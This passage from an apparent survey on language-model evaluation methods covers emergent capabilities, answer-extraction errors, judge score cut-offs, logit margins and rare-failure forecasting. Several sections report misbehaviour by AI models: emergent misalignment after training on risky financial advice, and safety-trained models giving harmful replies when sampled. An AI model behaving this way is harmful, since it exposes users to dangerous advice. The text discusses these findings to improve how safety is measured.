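In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how chance differences between training runs can cause jumps in performance from one model size to the next. Training one model per size cannot reveal this cause. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models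 fell into two groups, one that solved most of the problems and one that solved few. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, but a developer who trains one model per size will still see a jump whenever one model comes from the failing group and the next from the successful one.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the threshold did not create the groups. The researchers also added layers one at a time and found one abrupt change in what models could learn, with highly successful models first appearing at three layers.

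A similar split occurred in a language model. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the last layers of each with random weights, and continued training them on news text mixed with questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. Across copies, the loss on the test questions also had two peaks (p < 0.001), while the ordinary training loss had only one. Guessing would score 25%, and the copies near 0% had failed to learn to reply with a valid option, so the split mainly reflected whether a copy had learned the answer format rather than how much it knew.

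Evidence from larger collections of models is mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. But the models differ in architecture and training data, which could make a jump look gradual if it occurs at a different size in each family. Alpay and Alakkad asked a group of recent models for answers with several fields. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of small models' internal behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes sudden emergence as contested.

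These results are compatible. A threshold can create a jump when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, but a jump alone does not prove that a threshold is the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out real emergent abilities. To find out which explanation applies, a tester can rescore the stored outputs with a graded measure, add test items, and, if affordable, repeat the training with other seeds. Even if the graded scores change smoothly, the jump still matters to anyone who needs all ten fields to be correct.

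### Errors in extracting answers

A pass/fail check also has to find the answer in the model's reply, and if it fails to, a consistent model can look erratic. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such errors. They gave seven models (four open and three proprietary) questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. The templates differed in wording, in whether letters or numbers labelled the options, and in how the model should state its choice.

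The usual scoring methods compare the model's probabilities for the listed options on multiple-choice questions and match text by rule on open-ended ones. One such rule counts shared words, so "fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

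On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates when the probabilities of the options determined the answer. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of models also became more stable with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models.

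| Benchmark | Scored by option probabilities | Scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The ranking covers only four models, and on GPQA their order still changed considerably with the judge. The improvement also depends on how crude the original rule was. On MATH, where the rule already recognised equivalent formulas, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

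The result for multiple-choice questions is evidence against continuous scores as well as rigid text matching, because the faulty method read the model's probabilities directly, without parsing a reply. Some of the templates ask for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A plausible explanation is that the probabilities were read just before the model began that sentence, when an option was unlikely to come next. The margin between two options would have the same error, since it is calculated from the same probabilities.

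A lenient judge could have made the results look stable, so three students also labelled a sample of replies. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini made little difference on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini's answers. When Gemini graded its own answers, the standard deviation of its scores across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

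Some sensitivity to prompts remained. In the students' labels, correctness was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA's factual questions. Like Larsen's count of unstable requests, this figure is sensitive to rare exceptions. If each template had a 2.6% chance of changing the usual result, that would be enough to affect the other 27% of questions. The figure is therefore compatible with either a small effect of each template or a large effect on a few questions.

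The same scoring error affected older models. With the judge, Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues conclude that the instability came from the evaluation method. That conclusion holds if the test is meant to measure whether a model knows the answer. But if a program has to read the model's reply, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure, and the strict rule may be the better test.

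### Moving a judge's cut-off

Some judges give each reply a score instead of a label. A score can register the partial compliance that refusal labels miss, but testers often convert it back into pass or fail. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how much such a conversion can change the apparent result, using networks that compress images. The average error in the reconstructed images fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, some cut-offs made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly.

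Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, measured how moving the cut-off affects a safety result. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. Africa and Mani applied it to models they had deliberately given various faults. One fault was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice, also behaves harmfully on other subjects. GPT-4o rated how well each reply agreed with human values, from 0 to 100, and replies scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

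They then reapplied five cut-offs to 509,453 stored responses, from 20 evaluations before consistency training and 75 after it:

| Misaligned if score is below | Average change in misalignment rate | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points | 98.7% |
| 25 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 30 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 35 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |
| 40 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |

The effect had the same direction at every cut-off, but its size varied by a factor of four, which could change a conclusion. Elsewhere in the study, Africa and Mani use 5 points as one limit for calling a training method's effect non-neutral. By that standard, the average effect here would be too small at a cut-off of 30 but large enough at 35.

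The results at 25 and 30 are identical, as are those at 35 and 40. The judge probably gave mostly round scores, with many replies at exactly 20 and 30 and almost none in between. The five cut-offs would then be only three different tests. The effect would also depend on whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned. Under the study's rule it does not, and the effect is −4.3 points. Under a rule of "30 or below", the effect would be about −6.7.

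Africa and Mani take the larger effects at higher cut-offs as a sign that the training mainly removed borderline replies and had less effect on the most harmful ones. The changes in percentage points do not establish this, because more replies fall below a higher cut-off even before training. Suppose that 5%, 14% and 22% of replies scored below 20, 30 and 40 before training. Removing 30% of them at every level of harm would lower the rates by 1.5, 4.2 and 6.6 points, which almost exactly matches the observed pattern. Comparing the rates before and after training at each cut-off would show which explanation is right.

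The consistent direction is also limited evidence. The study's p-values treat the 75 trained models as independent tests, but the models share 20 starting points and so are not independent. They also gave more favourable results than the full experiment, in which 72% of 160 runs reduced emergent misalignment at the standard cut-off. The sweep does not show how a different cut-off would change the results of the less favourable runs.

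In other data, moving the cut-off can reverse the direction. Here are invented scores for 100 replies before and after a change to a model:

| Judge's score | Replies before | Replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 35 | 10 | 22 |
| 90 | 80 | 74 |

The change lowered the share of bad replies from 10% to 4% with a cut-off of 30, but raised it from 20% to 26% with a cut-off of 40. It removed some of the worst replies and added a larger number of mediocre ones, and a rate calculated at one cut-off reflects only one of these effects.

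Sweeping the cut-off avoids having to choose between them, and it needs no further calls to the judge:

1. Store the judge's raw score for every reply in both conditions.
2. For each score that the judge actually gave, compute the share of replies at or below it in each condition. Using the scores that occur, instead of evenly spaced cut-offs, avoids repeating the same test.
3. Plot both shares against the cut-off, and the difference between them.
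4. Draw confidence bands by resampling whole questions, and whole training runs if there are several.

The area between the two curves, counted as negative where their order reverses, equals the change in the average score. In the invented example, the average falls from 76.5 to 74.7. Unlike the average, the curves also show where on the scale the change occurred.

If the report needs a single headline rate, the tester should choose the cut-off before seeing the results and mark it on the plot. The right cut-off depends on how harmful false positives and false negatives would be for the decision at hand. The plot should also show a null comparison, because the noise in the judge's scores may vary across the scale.

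Other cut-offs in scoring need the same treatment. Africa and Mani discarded replies with a coherence score below 50 and counted clear refusals as fully aligned. If training makes harmful replies less coherent, more of them fall below the cut-off, and the misalignment rate drops even though the remaining replies are no safer. Varying the coherence cut-off and reporting the share of replies discarded in each condition would reveal this.

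## Limits of logit margins and distribution distances

Margins and distances have other weaknesses besides the rounding errors that can distort a KL figure. The size of a margin depends on the scale of a model's logits, which differs between models. A measurement at one token may have little to do with the reply a user receives. Many commercial services also don't reveal logits.

### The scale of the logits

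Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the margins nor the probabilities. Doubling every logit doubles every margin. It also makes the probabilities more extreme, exactly as halving the temperature would, but the most probable token stays the same, so greedy answers don't change.

Consider a yes/no model A and a model B whose logits are always twice as large. Under greedy decoding, nobody could tell them apart. A rewording that lowers A's margin for "yes" from 2 to 1 on some question lowers B's from 4 to 2:

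| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) | 88.1% → 73.1% | 98.2% → 88.1% |
| Change in margin (nats) | 1 | 2 |
| Total variation | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.067 | 0.073 |

B moved twice as far as A in margin, but A moved one and a half times as far as B in total variation, and their KL divergences are almost equal. If the operator samples answers at a temperature of 1, the two models behave differently, and total variation measures the change in the share of "no" answers. The factor of two is meaningless under greedy decoding, and a fair comparison should remove it.

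One remedy is to divide each margin by the model's noise. If A's margins vary by 0.1 across repeated runs and B's by 0.2, the rewording moved both by 10 noise units. This method assumes that the noise is about equally large on all items and comes from a relevant source. Variation between two restarts, for example, doesn't show how a model responds to paraphrases. The method also fails if there is no noise, as with the kernels that gave Rane identical text on every run.

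A tester can instead divide by the standard deviation of the model's margins over a fixed set of questions. This assumes that both models' margins would have the same spread if their logits were on the same scale. But a model that has learned to answer more decisively also has widely spread margins. In the Qwen3 reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, wider margins were the main reason larger models flipped less, and dividing by the standard deviation would hide much of that improvement.

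Fitting a temperature to each model, as Khan and Tiwari did after deleting layers, makes its probabilities match its accuracy. This requires questions with known answers and assumes that one temperature suits all of them.

### Large margins that are not stable

Whether a disturbance changes an answer depends on the margin and on how fast the margin falls as the model's internal state moves. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, apply a standard guarantee based on both. Let m be the margin over the closest rival. If no margin over a rival changes by more than L per unit of movement within a distance R of the current state, then no movement shorter than both R and m/L can change the token. If R is large enough, a token with a margin of 4 and an L of 8 is safe up to a distance of 0.5, while a token with a margin of 1 and an L of 0.5 is safe up to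 2. Doubling the logits doubles both m and L, so m/L also avoids the margin's dependence on scale.

Computing L for a real network is hard. Du and Ma approximate it by the slope of the margin at the current state, which gives the score

ρ = m / ‖∇m‖

The score is the smaller of the values for the two closest rivals. The tests used ELF, a diffusion language model that gradually turns random numbers into a representation of a whole text and converts it to tokens only at the end. These representations were shifted by four fixed amounts, either in a random direction or along the gradient that favours the top rival, to record which tokens changed.

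For pushes towards the rival, the adjusted score predicted flips better than the raw margin in all nine conditions that allowed a comparison. It ranked a flipped case as less stable than an unflipped one in 81–100% of pairs, compared with 42–86% for the raw margin. Most of this advantage arose because the adjusted score also used the size of the push. When Du and Ma accounted for push size in the raw margin too, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and 7.5 percentage points, and in four conditions it was indistinguishable from zero. For random directions, the adjusted score had no clear advantage, and in five of eleven conditions random pushes caused no flips.

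The adjusted score is not a guarantee either. Of 198 pushes towards the rival that were shorter than ρ, 27 flipped the token, because the slope at the starting point can change further out. Du and Ma use the formula 1 + x − 100x² to make a similar point. If a margin follows this formula as the state moves by x, it starts at 1 with a slope of 1. A straight-line estimate would put the boundary at a distance of 1, but the margin reaches zero at about 0.1.

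Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose another measure of how far the internal state can move, the Token Constraint Bound. They describe it as the largest disturbance a model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly. The formula, however, limits the change in the whole distribution:

δ = ε / √(Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

Here ε is a tolerance the tester chooses, pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is the vector the model multiplies with its internal state to get that token's logit, and μ is the probability-weighted average of these vectors. The formula does not include the gap between the leading token and the runner-up. For two tokens tied at 50% each, the pᵢ² add up to 0.5, and for 100 tied tokens they add up to 0.01. If all the vectors are equally far from μ, δ is about seven times as large for the 100-way tie, although in both cases the slightest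 movement can change the leading token.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 309 varied prompts, δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of competing tokens and −0.40 with the margin. A larger margin went with a larger δ only among 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, where the correlation was 0.62. Liu and colleagues use "confident but unstable" for predictions with a high probability or margin but a low δ. The probabilities of these predictions respond strongly to small movements, but δ alone doesn't determine whether the answer would flip.

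Neither the margin nor δ indicates whether the answer is right. When Liu and colleagues added the clarification "7 days" to a maths problem, the margin rose from 3.25 to 5.23 and δ rose from 8 to 47, but accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

### The first token and the full reply

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested the assumption behind first-token margins, that the first token determines the answer. They gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice questions about public opinion, each with its options in ten different orders. They checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained many of the mismatches but not all. A reply that begins with "Sure", for instance, also puts the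 answer after the first token.

On MMLU's exam questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 41.0% when its answers were read from its replies and 34.9% when they were read from its first tokens. For three Mistral models, the two scores were within a point, even though 9–15% of the individual answers differed. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't rule out mismatches between the two methods, just as it doesn't rule out flips.

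Measured consistency also depends on whether a test uses the first token or the written answer. When Wang, Ma and colleagues reordered the options, the written answers varied less than the first-token answers in five of the six models. For a model that refuses half of the questions, some of that stability may come from repeated refusals rather than from choosing the same option each time. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its text.

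In newer models, the first token may reflect little more than stylistic habit. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 99.5% on school maths problems. A probability that high implies a margin of at least 5 nats. Yet the model solved nearly as many problems when the researchers forced it to begin with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth most likely. The version without chat training had much less extreme probabilities, and its success rate fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth.

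Reasoning widens the gap between a first-token reading and the model's written answer, because the reading is taken before the model has worked out an answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of direct answer, requested and forced, in 36 models. They told the model to give only its final answer in both cases, but for forced answers they also wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. Despite the instruction, 29 open models exceeded 16 tokens in an average of 43% of their requested answers to maths questions, often because they were working out the solution. On the competition problems of MATH-500, these long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions.

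Even with its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models, gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced answers.

How an answer is obtained can even reverse the apparent effect of a prompt. On school maths problems, Ariel and colleagues put five example questions with bare answers before the real question. Average accuracy fell by 5.7 points for requested answers and rose by 2.9 points for forced ones. The examples nearly stopped spontaneous reasoning, cutting the share of long requested answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. A tester who used only forced answers would have missed the drop in accuracy that affects anyone who simply asks for the answer.

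Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, studied evaluations that ask for reasoning but read the answer before the model has written any. Adding "Let me think step by step." and then immediately reading the option letters lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on science questions from 80.8% to 45.5%. The model picked the first option 94% of the time. When it could write out its reasoning, accuracy recovered to 75.2%.

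On the questions with images, the letters together had about 1.5 billionths of the probability at that point. Their low probability alone did not cause the failure, because without the instruction they had only 14 times as much, and their probabilities still ranked the options well. The instruction also changed how the letters ranked by probability, as the full-sentence templates in the previous section may have done. The effect varied widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 6 on another benchmark.

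*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) gets probabilities from a reasoning model by inserting an empty reasoning block and reading the next token, which amounts to forcing an answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) defends forced yes/no readings because they are repeatable and don't depend on written reasoning that may be unreliable. It concedes that they may underuse the model's ability, and that replacing YES/NO with True/False can shift the probabilities by 0.1.

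The tester can instead let the model reason and then read the logits just before its final answer. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) does this and adds up the probabilities of all accepted variants of an answer, so that "YES" and "yes" don't count as separate answers. But the margin applies only to the reasoning that came before it. If half of the model's attempts end with 99.9% for "yes" and the other half with 99.9% for "no", every margin has a size of 6.9 nats, yet the model says "yes" only half of the time. The tester therefore has to sample many attempts and average the probabilities.

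### Temperature and the criterion

Temperature does not change the logits, so one might expect it to shift the criterion but not the sensitivity, much as changing the rewards does in experiments with people. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, preregistered this prediction and tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers in total.

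The evidence was the average log-probability per token of the model's own answer. Sensitivity was the AUC, the chance that a right answer has a higher value than a wrong one, which is 0.5 if the value is uninformative. As the temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and dataset. The criterion also rose, while accuracy fell. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

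The analogy fails because temperature changes the answer, whereas people in a reward experiment judge the same stimulus whatever the reward. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of log-probabilities, not to better knowledge. Part of the increase may come from improbable wrong answers, which a model samples more often at high temperatures and which are easy to recognise by their low probability. The scoring also missed 30.1% of the correct answers in a spot check. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures alike, but this is less certain when the answers change.

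In a refusal test, raising the temperature can mainly lower sensitivity. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and the refusal margin is +2.94 for every harmful request and −2.20 for every harmless one. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. A temperature of 2 halves the margins and changes these rates to 81% and 25%. The sensitivity d′ falls from 2.9 to 1.6, while the criterion c only moves from −0.18 to −0.11. Values of d′ and c are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

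Cacioli also found that log-probabilities are higher for familiar wording. In most conditions, a correct answer from the answer key had a lower average log-probability than the model's own wrong answer. The same correct answers were clearly distinguishable from wrong answers picked at random. This is another reason a refusal margin depends on the wording of the two replies.

### What people call consistent

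People may disagree with an automatic measure about which replies are consistent. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had three open models write ten replies to each of 100 prompts, half reading-comprehension questions and half taken from real chats. Then 2,976 participants rated pairs of replies for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. The researchers measured the consistency of the replies to each prompt by their average similarity.

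Across all pairs, four automatic measures of similarity had correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the ratings. The best was the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that should be similar when the texts have similar meanings. For Llama-3.2-3B, the encoder's correlation with the ratings was 0.91 on the reading questions but only 0.70 on the real chats, so a measure that works on a benchmark may work less well in ordinary use.

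Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from the logits. At each token they computed the probability, its negative logarithm, the entropy (how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens) and a ratio of differences between the largest logits. They took the mean, sum, minimum and maximum of each over the reply and combined these 16 scores in a linear formula fitted to the ratings. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, compared with 0.81 for the Universal Sentence Encoder. The best single score was the highest entropy at any token, with a correlation of 0.75. The ratio does not change when all logits double, which solves the scale problem, but its correlation was at most 0.37.

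The formula is fast because it does not compare replies with one another. But Wu and colleagues fitted it to the ratings, which gave it an advantage over the embedding model. Their cross-validation also appears to have held out single replies instead of whole prompts, so the formula may have been fitted to other replies to the same prompts as the test replies. They could not determine how many rated replies a new application would need. The tests covered short replies from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and weights fitted to these models' entropies may not suit a model with a different scale.

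### Estimating probabilities from samples

Some commercial services return the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, as *Do Stop Me Now* notes for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. If both answers are on the list, the tester can compute their margin exactly. If the rival answer is missing, its log-probability is no higher than that of the twentieth token, which gives a lower limit on the margin.

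Without any log-probabilities, the tester has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If a model gives the minority answer with probability q, the chance that n independent draws all agree on the other answer is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that is still compatible with unanimous draws, such as the 13% for 21 draws in the tests of user pressure:

| Agreeing draws | Largest minority share | Smallest margin (nats) | Margin after adding 0.5 to both counts |
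|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Unanimous draws therefore put a lower limit on the margin but no upper limit. The usual correction, adding 0.5 to both counts, gives a finite estimate, but the last column shows that this estimate depends entirely on the number of draws. Samples also depend on the service's settings. If the service excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, a rare answer may never appear, however many draws the tester makes.

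Like the instability scores for irrelevant text, distances estimated from samples include chance differences. If a model is evenly split between two answers and nothing changes, the total variation distance between two sets of 20 draws will still average about 0.13.

### Testing sampled replies for a difference

Free-text replies rarely repeat word for word, so counting identical answers doesn't work for them. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that needs only the replies:

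1. Sample k replies to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Embed every reply, and compute the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for all pairs of original replies and for all pairs of one original and one changed reply.
3. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities.
4. Pool the 2k replies, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recompute the divergence. Repeat this many times.

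The p-value is (1 + the number of random divisions with a divergence at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of divisions). If 9 of 999 divisions reach the real value, p is 0.01. The tester must shuffle whole replies because the similarities are not independent. Shuffling needs no further calls to the model. Since similarities seldom repeat exactly, the tester usually has to sort them into bins before computing the divergence, which reintroduces cut-offs to a small extent.

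This statistic can miss a change when the original model is at the decision boundary. Suppose a model is evenly split between recommending surgery and radiation, and two replies count as similar only if they recommend the same treatment. About half of the pairs of original replies match. If the changed model always recommends surgery, about half of the mixed pairs, each with one original and one changed reply, also match, so the divergence is close to zero and the test detects no change. Swapping the two conditions reveals the change, because all pairs of changed replies match.

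The choice of embedding matters even more. Rauba and colleagues assume that if people judge two pairs of replies to be equally similar, they are also equally similar in the embedding. The ratings that Wu and colleagues collected fit this assumption only partly, and less well on real chats. Rauba and colleagues also caution that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift under the chosen similarity function.

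An embedding may place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together because nearly all the words match, and the test could then miss a tenfold change in dose. The test could also find a large difference between two replies that give the same medical advice when one is more polite. A similarity function that compares only the dose would avoid both errors, but someone has to decide that the dose matters and how large a difference counts. To check an embedding for a particular use, the tester can ask people who know the subject to label pairs of replies as equivalent or importantly different, then see whether the embedding separates the two groups.

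## Choosing measures for safety decisions

People deciding whether to release a model or replace it with a compressed copy can count its failures or measure how far its probabilities have moved. These two measures often give conflicting results, and people disagree about which should be given more weight.

### Events, margins and decisions

One view is that safety decisions should depend on the rate of harmful events. A reply can hurt someone only if the model produces it, and a drop in the refusal margin from 10 nats to 5 does no harm by itself. Margins and distances are also unreliable substitutes for outcomes. KL divergence could not rank the best compressed copies that Nikolić and colleagues tested, and a first-token score may have little to do with the full reply.

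The opposing view is that event counts reveal a problem too late. In the training that Chen and colleagues studied, a refusal margin can change a lot before any reply does. A model whose margins have all halved can still refuse every request in a test, and a small further change may cause many failures at once. A measure that registers only failures cannot help prevent the first one, which matters if a failure would be irreversible.

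Others hold that the measure should match what the decision depends on. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reached this conclusion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which compares methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. On small models with one to four layers, their method was usually better than its strongest rival if overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The rival tends to overestimate, so it could do better if underestimates counted for much more. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the rival, even though it is more biased.

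This last view is the most convincing, because operators need different things. Software that reuses stored outputs needs exact agreement, so its operator cares about flips. The operator of a public chatbot needs to know how often it will give a harmful reply. But under this view a tester could pick the most flattering measure after the test, and people may disagree about how serious each kind of error is. Both are reasons to settle the measure and the seriousness of each error before the test.

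### Two models that refuse everything

Suppose two models refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a test under greedy decoding. Suppose also that every reply is a two-way choice between refusing and complying, with a refusal margin of 4 nats in model A and 10 nats in model B. At a temperature of 1, the probability of complying is 1 / (1 + exp(m)):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | 4 nats | 10 nats |
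| Failures in the greedy test | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance when sampled | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| Expected failures in a million harmful requests | 18,000 | 45 |

The greedy test does not distinguish the models. A test with 1,000 sampled replies would probably produce about 18 failures in A and none in B. But zero failures in 1,000 independent trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is more than 60 times B's true rate. A tester would need about 66,000 trials without a failure to lower this limit to B's true rate.

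A margin between two particular replies does not give the compliance rate, because the probability of complying is spread over many different replies, and some replies are neither full refusals nor full answers. If there were only two possible replies, the margin would give the rate with far less work.

Averaging the margins can also hide a small group of low-margin requests, even for two-way choices. If 1% of the requests to model B had a margin of 1 nat and the rest had a margin of 10, the average would still be 9.9. But B would comply with 27% of those low-margin requests, which would raise its overall compliance rate to about 0.27%, or 60 times its previous level.

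A better quantity is the probability that a sampled reply to a given request is harmful. Like a margin, it varies continuously, but it refers to complete replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared it with greedy results by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from five safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

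Like Larsen's count of unstable requests, these last two figures are sensitive to rare judging errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never produced harm would have a 63% chance of being counted. The estimated probability for that request would be off by only 0.01 percentage points, which matters little unless the true probability is equally small.

### Setting a cut-off from costs

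A probability of harm does not by itself determine what to do. Suppose a filter can block a request or let it through, and the request is harmful with probability p. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and letting it through costs p × C(miss). Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. A cut-off at a margin of zero, where both outcomes are equally likely, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

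The rule also requires p to be correct for the requests the filter will receive. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on a test set in which half of the requests are harmful, and an operator then uses it on traffic in which 1% are harmful. A request that scores 25% now has only about a 0.3% probability of being harmful. If each kind of error is as bad as before, the operator should block only requests that score above 97%.

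The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the blocked request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass some queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned them conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If such a fallback halves the harm from a false alarm, the cut-off in the example falls from 25% to 14%.

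A miss can also do more harm for some kinds of request than for others. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked them in compiled programs, where attackers use them more often.

### A cut-off that no longer fits

Retraining a model can make an old cut-off wrong. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small language model predicts what will happen when a simulated robot pushes a cube past a protected object. It assigns probabilities to twelve outcomes, nine of which are hazards because the cube drops or something touches the object. The robot goes ahead if the total probability of a hazard is at most 23%. The researchers chose this cut-off on separate layouts, counting a hazard as three times as bad as a success is good, so it is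 close to the 25% that the formula gives.

They then trained the model further on comparisons. A simulated judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened, and the Bradley-Terry training objective raised the probability of the winner relative to the loser. An outcome that never occurs can win if the other is even further from what happened. As a result, this training moved about 40% of the model's probability onto outcomes that the simulation never produced in the given situation.

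With the old cut-off, false rejections rose from 1.7% to 12.8% in one training run and 13.2% in another, while false permissions fell from 3.7% to zero. Average utility (the probability of success minus three times the probability of a hazard) fell from 13.2 to 10.3 points per decision. When Shi and colleagues reset the cut-off to 46% for one run and 42% for the other, utility returned to 13.4 and 13.1. The training had inflated the hazard probabilities but largely kept the pushes in the right order of risk, so a higher cut-off could compensate.

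Resetting the cut-off required the true hazard frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. It also did not help the robot choose between several pushes, because that choice uses no cut-off. These choices were still 4.7 and 5.9 points worse than those of a second model, which Shi and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with an objective that accounts for the judge's rule.

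Whether the old cut-off does harm depends on how heavily hazards are weighted against successes. When a hazard counted nine times as much as a success, the model with inflated probabilities did 5 to 6 points better than the second model, because its excessive caution prevented heavily penalized errors. The average loss also fell below one point when the researchers removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list. The study covers one task and one 1.5-billion-parameter model, but any filter with a fixed cut-off could have the same problem after an update.

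### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test but will occur among millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts these failures from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so the paper forecasts how the highest probability grows with the number of requests.

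The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Another one-third reduction gives about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests, and one more gives 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

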